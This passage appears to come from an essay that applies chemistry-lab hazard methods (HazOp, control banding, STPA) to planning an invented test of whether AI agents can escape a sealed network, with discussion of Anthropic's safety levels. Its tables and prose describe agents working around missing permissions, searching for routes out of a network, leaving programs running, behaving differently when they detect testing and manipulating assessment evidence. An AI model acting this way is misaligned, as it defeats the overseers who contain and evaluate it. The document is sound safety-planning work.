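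The analysis is much less useful for the third step, running the agents, because they choose their own actions and nobody can list these beforehand. The researcher can still list the worst an agent could do with each tool. For example, an agent that can write programs might leave one running after its own run has ended.

### Guide words for the settings of the test

A HazOp needs parameters rather than a list of the agents' actions. The table crosses four settings of the test with four guide words.

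| Parameter | More | Less | No | Other than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | More agents run than anyone can watch | Some fail to start, and staff restart them without the usual checks | None start, and staff loosen the settings to find out why | Agents from a different model run |
| Run length | Runs continue after staff go home | A run ends before the agent has undone its changes | Nobody has set a time limit | Runs overlap, and later agents use files that earlier ones left |
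| Network access | Agents can reach the internet | An agent cannot reach its target and looks for another route | The monitor loses its connection too, so staff cannot see or stop the runs | The connection leads to the group's own office network |
| Permissions | An agent can create accounts or start more agents | An agent lacks a permission that the task requires and works around it | An agent cannot end its own run | An agent uses someone else's password |

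The columns for "less" and "no" contain the least obvious questions. Less access can make the task impossible or disconnect the monitor, even though it sounds safer. The table also benefits from hindsight, because the incidents of 2026 involved an open connection, faulty task instructions and an agent with no way to stop. A group that drew it up a year earlier might have filled in the first column and left much of the rest blank.

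The matrix has no row for messages between agents, although agents can exchange them through the shared folder. A team would have to add that row, just as an explosives laboratory would have to add one for friction to the American Chemical Society's version.

As with the 10 g batch at Texas Tech, the reviewers should take the earlier, smaller test as the baseline and ask why the group needs 1,000 runs. The margin of error for a success rate *p* after *n* runs is roughly:

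Margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If the true rate is about 30 per cent, the margin of error is 9 percentage points with 100 runs, 5 with 300 and 3 with 1,000. A group that only needs to know whether the rate is nearer 30 or 50 per cent can stop at 100 runs. It could also do them in ten batches of ten on the office machine, which would take 40 hours but leave the network unchanged and give staff time to look at each batch.

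### A band for capability and access

Control banding for this test could be based on what the model can do and what it can access. The following scheme is also invented.

| What the model can do | Sealed network | Office network | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at easy practice attacks | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 |
| Succeeds at some | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 |
| Succeeds at most, or nobody knows | Band 3 | Band 4 | Band 4 |

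Experiments in band 1 would need only a written plan. Band 2 would add a check of the network, and band 3 would add review by a second person and live monitoring by someone who can stop the runs. Band 4 would add approval from outside the group.

The new model starts in band 3 because nobody knows its abilities. It finds the file in three of ten runs, but moving it down to band 2 would be premature because those runs tested only one kind of attack.

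The "sealed" column should apply only to networks that someone has checked, and it is safer to treat the rest as open. Assigning bands by intended access would have put Anthropic's tests, which were supposed to be closed, in too low a band.

The number of agents does not affect the band, so a test with 1,000 agents has the same controls as one with 10. The American Chemical Society's levels have the same weakness. The group needs a separate limit on quantity.

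### When enlargement needs fresh approval

The approval for the first test could cover at most 20 agents at a time and 100 agent-hours in total:

Agent-hours = number of agents × hours per run

The first test uses 40 agent-hours and the enlarged one uses 4,000. The group needs to limit both agent-hours and the number of agents, because a limit on agent-hours alone would let it run 1,000 agents for six minutes, and a limit on agents alone would let it run 20 for months. A change of model, tools, permissions or network should also require new approval, however few agents take part. AISI's agents went out of scope while staff were relying on a judgement about internet access that they had made for earlier models.

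The figure of 20 is a guess at how many agents one researcher could watch, and another group might reasonably choose 5 or 50. Explosives laboratories also differed in their milligram limits.

The reviewer of the larger test will probably ask whether any agent tried to leave the network during the first one. Even if none did, ten runs are weak evidence. The highest rate of attempts that *n* clean runs leave plausible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is:

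Highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without an attempt | Highest plausible rate | Attempts in 1,000 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 per cent | 259 |
| 30 | 9.5 per cent | 95 |
| 100 | 3.0 per cent | 30 |
| 300 | 1.0 per cent | 10 |

These figures assume that the runs are independent and that the monitor notices every attempt. The true rate may be far lower, but the reviewer cannot tell that from ten runs. Approval should therefore depend mainly on whether the network would contain the agents if many of them tried to leave it. The Texas Tech students instead relied on the good record of a few small wet samples.

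### Four questions for each method

The next table compares the methods using the same four questions. It includes checklists and structured SOPs, the two remaining methods in the American Chemical Society's guide. The times are rough estimates for the invented test.

| Method | Must the hazard's properties be known? | Must the steps be known? | Does it cover harm to outsiders? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
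| Job hazard analysis | Partly, because someone has to name a hazard for each step | Yes, so it suits the setup but not the agents' actions | Only if the researcher adds them, since it focuses on the worker | One or two hours |
| What-if analysis with guide words | Less than for the others, because the words suggest deviations | No, but the settings must be | Yes, if a reviewer thinks of them | Half a day |
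| Control banding | Yes, unless the group treats unknown abilities as high | No | Yes, through the access column | Minutes |
| Checklist | Yes | Yes | Only if the list mentions them | Minutes |
| Structured SOP | Partly, because it includes a search for past experience | Yes | Only if the researcher adds them | Several days |
| Approval threshold | No | No | Indirectly, by limiting the test | Minutes to check, longer if a review follows |

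A checklist would work well for repeating the 10-agent test, because the group would already know which steps matter. A structured SOP takes too long for a test that changes every week, but it could suit a network that many groups will use for a year.

The threshold depends least on foresight, but it doesn't identify what could go wrong, so someone who approves the larger test still needs the guide words or something similar. How well the guide words work depends on who uses them. For example, a network engineer from outside the group would be more likely than its members to ask whether the monitor uses the same connection as the agents.

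### Where the comparison with chemistry fails

Sheri Sangji could have read a safety data sheet and a supplier's bulletin on tert-butyllithium, but no comparable document lists everything a new AI model can do. Developers publish test results, but a model may do something nobody thought to test for. The Texas Tech explosive is a closer comparison because it was also new and had no published hazard data. Even so, the students knew that it belonged to a family of dangerous compounds and that a larger mass would release more energy.

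Limiting the number of AI agents reduces the probability of harm more reliably than its severity, whereas limiting the amount of an explosive mainly reduces the severity. If each agent independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping, the chance of at least one escape is about 1 per cent with 10 agents and 63 per cent with 1,000, but a single agent that escapes can do serious damage.

A capability test is also circular, because the group must know what the model can do to choose the controls, but must run the model to find out. The group can partly address this by starting with the least access and adding more in stages. That may not be enough, because relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, a possibility that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations.

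Unlike a chemical, an AI agent may respond to the controls placed on it. Benzene vapour may leak through a gap in a fume hood without searching for one, whereas an agent trying to complete a task may test every route out of its network. It may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and the same *Risk Report* acknowledges that such recognition may be more common than Anthropic believes. A rehearsal with a simple program could therefore show that the network blocks known routes, but not that it would stop a capable agent.

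The people at risk are different too. At UCLA, Texas Tech and Hawaii, the person doing the experiment suffered the worst injuries. That person had a strong reason to be careful, but this did not prevent the accidents. The AI incidents harmed or endangered outside organisations, which had not agreed to take part and could not question the plan. The reviewers of an AI test should therefore include someone who has no stake in its results and who considers the risk to people outside the organisation running it.

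AI experiments have some advantages over chemistry experiments. The group can copy the whole network, try the stop command on harmless programs and keep a complete record of each run. A developer can also change the hazard by retraining the model or removing one of its tools.

### Published hazard analyses of AI

Researchers proposed borrowing such methods well before the incidents of 2026. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that performs at least as well as people on a wide variety of mental tasks. The two researchers selected ten techniques:

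| Purpose | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Identify risks | Scenario analysis, fishbone method, risk typologies and taxonomies |
| Analyse risks | Causal mapping, Delphi technique, cross-impact analysis, bow tie analysis, system-theoretic process analysis |
| Evaluate risks | Checklists, risk matrices |

Of these techniques, only checklists are also among the American Chemical Society's five methods, although risk matrices resemble the ratings of severity and probability in the society's guide. Koessler and Schuett most strongly recommended risk typologies, risk matrices and the Delphi technique, which collects experts' forecasts.

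Koessler and Schuett left out techniques that help people perform routine tasks reliably, and those that engineers originally developed to assess hardware. This made sense because they were studying catastrophes, such as one that kills several million people. Their reasoning is a weaker case against using job hazard analysis for a single test, because people still have to configure the network correctly each time. They also said that both groups of techniques might become more relevant.

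Their paper reviews existing techniques but does not try them on a real system. They warn that the ten techniques are insufficient and that companies also need to test models for dangerous capabilities and tendencies. They cite earlier adaptations to AI, including a 2015 HazOp by Zendel and others and two versions of failure mode and effects analysis, from 2020 and 2022.

Later work has focused on the connections between people, software and models. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with the losses to avoid. The analyst then maps who or what controls each part of the system and asks how each command could lead to harm. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a published scenario and concluded that it can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. This was an exercise on paper, so it does not show how many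 accidents the method would prevent.

STPA asks four questions about every command. The table applies them to the command that stops the invented test.

| Situation | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command | An alarm sounds at night, when no one is on duty |
| The command itself causes harm | Stopping the machines erases the record of what the agents did |
| The timing or order is wrong | Staff reconnect the network before every agent has stopped |
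| The duration is wrong | The test resumes before anyone has found the cause |

These questions overlap with HazOp's guide words, but they cover the controls as well as the agents. Mylius argues that STPA fills gaps in HazOp and failure mode analysis because some failures arise from interactions between parts that all work as designed. For example, the failure in the third row could occur even if the network and the stop command both worked as designed.

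Other researchers have continued with the older methods. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* proposes a version of failure mode analysis that links each failure to its causes, warning signs and controls. It covers data, models, tools and organisations, and lists weak change control among the conditions that affect whether people detect and contain a failure. A 2025 paper cited in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) applies failure mode analysis to developing machine-learning systems for safety-critical uses. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) includes HazOp in a list of strategies for systems built on large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind most current agents.

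Studying past incidents is useful but cannot replace these analyses. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) identifies types of failure from public incident reports, but according to the paper, public data are not enough to examine a system's components or controls.

According to Mylius, AI companies' safety frameworks in 2025 mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but described no systematic way of identifying hazards. Anthropic's August 2026 report has sections on reviewing models before internal use and on closed environments for training and tests, so at least one company has since documented more of its process.

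### AI Safety Levels as bands

Like the American Chemical Society's chemical safety levels, Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) match a fixed set of safeguards to each level of danger. Anthropic introduced them in its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy was the first published framework of its kind, and 11 other companies have adopted similar ones.

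According to AGORA's summary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, the 2024 edition required ASL-2 safeguards for then-current models and ASL-3 safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities, such as helping people to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to the company's history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), the plans for ASL-3 included restricted access, filters on questions and answers, later checks for misuse, and a rapid response when someone got around the safeguards.

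Anthropic has since reduced the role of the levels:

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | "ASL" refers to groups of safeguards and no longer to models; a reasoned case replaces tests chosen in advance |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define the tests for the next level early, because dangerous abilities do not fall naturally into levels |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Arguments for safety replace fixed lists of safeguards for future models |
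| 3.4, July 2026 | The levels still describe safeguards for existing models only |

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still defined the ASL standards as sets of technical and operational measures. The July 2026 version calls a specific list of controls for future models "overly rigid". The ASL levels have not disappeared, however, and in the February 2026 version Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against help with chemical and biological weapons.

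The change made the policy more flexible but also more dependent on judgement. The February version acknowledges that organisations may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. For example, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Assessors can therefore agree about the danger but disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

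Such a decision can be more uncertain for AI than in chemistry, where a chemist can usually weigh a sample to see whether it is over a limit. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. In a document dated one day earlier, the company stated that its newest model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the company based the first on models it expected to build.

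Critics saw the February rewrite as a retreat. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that the company had abandoned its commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. GovAI responded to such criticism by arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not follow. Both points have merit, but neither shows whether fixed bands work.

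Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found several minor lapses, such as a round of tests that finished three days late. These findings show how closely the company followed its rules, but not whether each level had the right safeguards.

The levels would also have helped little with the invented experiment. They mainly concern misuse and theft of a model, and the 2024 version required only access controls and monitoring for safety tests at ASL-3. A researcher could not learn from an ASL-3 label whether the practice network is sealed. After its incidents, Anthropic adopted a short list of fixed checks for such tests. A fixed list is less of a problem for these tests, because researchers need to check a closed network whichever model runs in it.

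### Delay and unforeseen hazards

The main practical objection is that such reviews slow research, and Anthropic's experience gives it some support. The first version of the company's policy required comprehensive tests every three months. Anthropic found that this schedule made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones, so it extended the interval to six months. A research group that had to complete a full HazOp every week might similarly do it poorly.

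STPA can take even longer. Mylius describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects whose early correction "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". If that estimate is right, the pilot was well worth the time, but the estimate depends on a judgement about what would have happened if the defects had been fixed earlier. Mylius adds that an organisation can start with the worst possible losses and get useful results from a modest effort.

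The hypothetical test needs far less analysis. Going through the guide words would take half a day, while reading the records of 1,000 runs would take 167 hours. After the analysis, the group might decide to do only 100 runs. Repeats of the small test would need only a checklist.

Language models could help write the analysis, and Mylius expects them to do more of the work when the method is systematic. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of AI tools for failure mode analysis, reports that language models speed up drafting and suggest new failures, but that their risk scores are inconsistent and people have to check the results. Using the model under test, or a closely related one, to help write the analysis creates a further problem. Anthropic's February policy warns that highly capable AI systems might manipulate the evidence people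 use to assess them.

Companies also worry that competitors will move ahead while they wait. In November 2026 Anthropic accepted much longer delays than an experiment review would cause. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, it postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It also introduced a 14-day wait before a new model may help improve later ones, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days. The company said the postponement helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, but it did not report how many of these could have caused an accident.

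Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies need to slow down enough to proceed safely. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Amodei wants a law requiring companies to assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. Such a law would reduce the advantage of skipping the assessment. In a 2023 survey that Koessler and Schuett cite, 94 per cent of 51 experts thought AGI companies should assess risks before training. These proposals concern whole models, so a company could comply with them and still run a badly planned test.

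The other objection is that a review can only cover hazards that someone imagines. Anthropic abandoned tests chosen in advance for a similar reason, saying they may miss emerging risks. The objection applies less to controls that work against many kinds of failure. A network with no outside connection would block an escape method that needed one, even if no reviewer had thought of that method.

Mathur also reports that Anthropic now assesses major algorithmic advances for safety and for how well people can monitor the result before using them in training. This is a form of change control, and it does not require predicting the exact failure. The invented group could adopt a smaller version by stopping after each batch of ten runs to look for unexpected behaviour.
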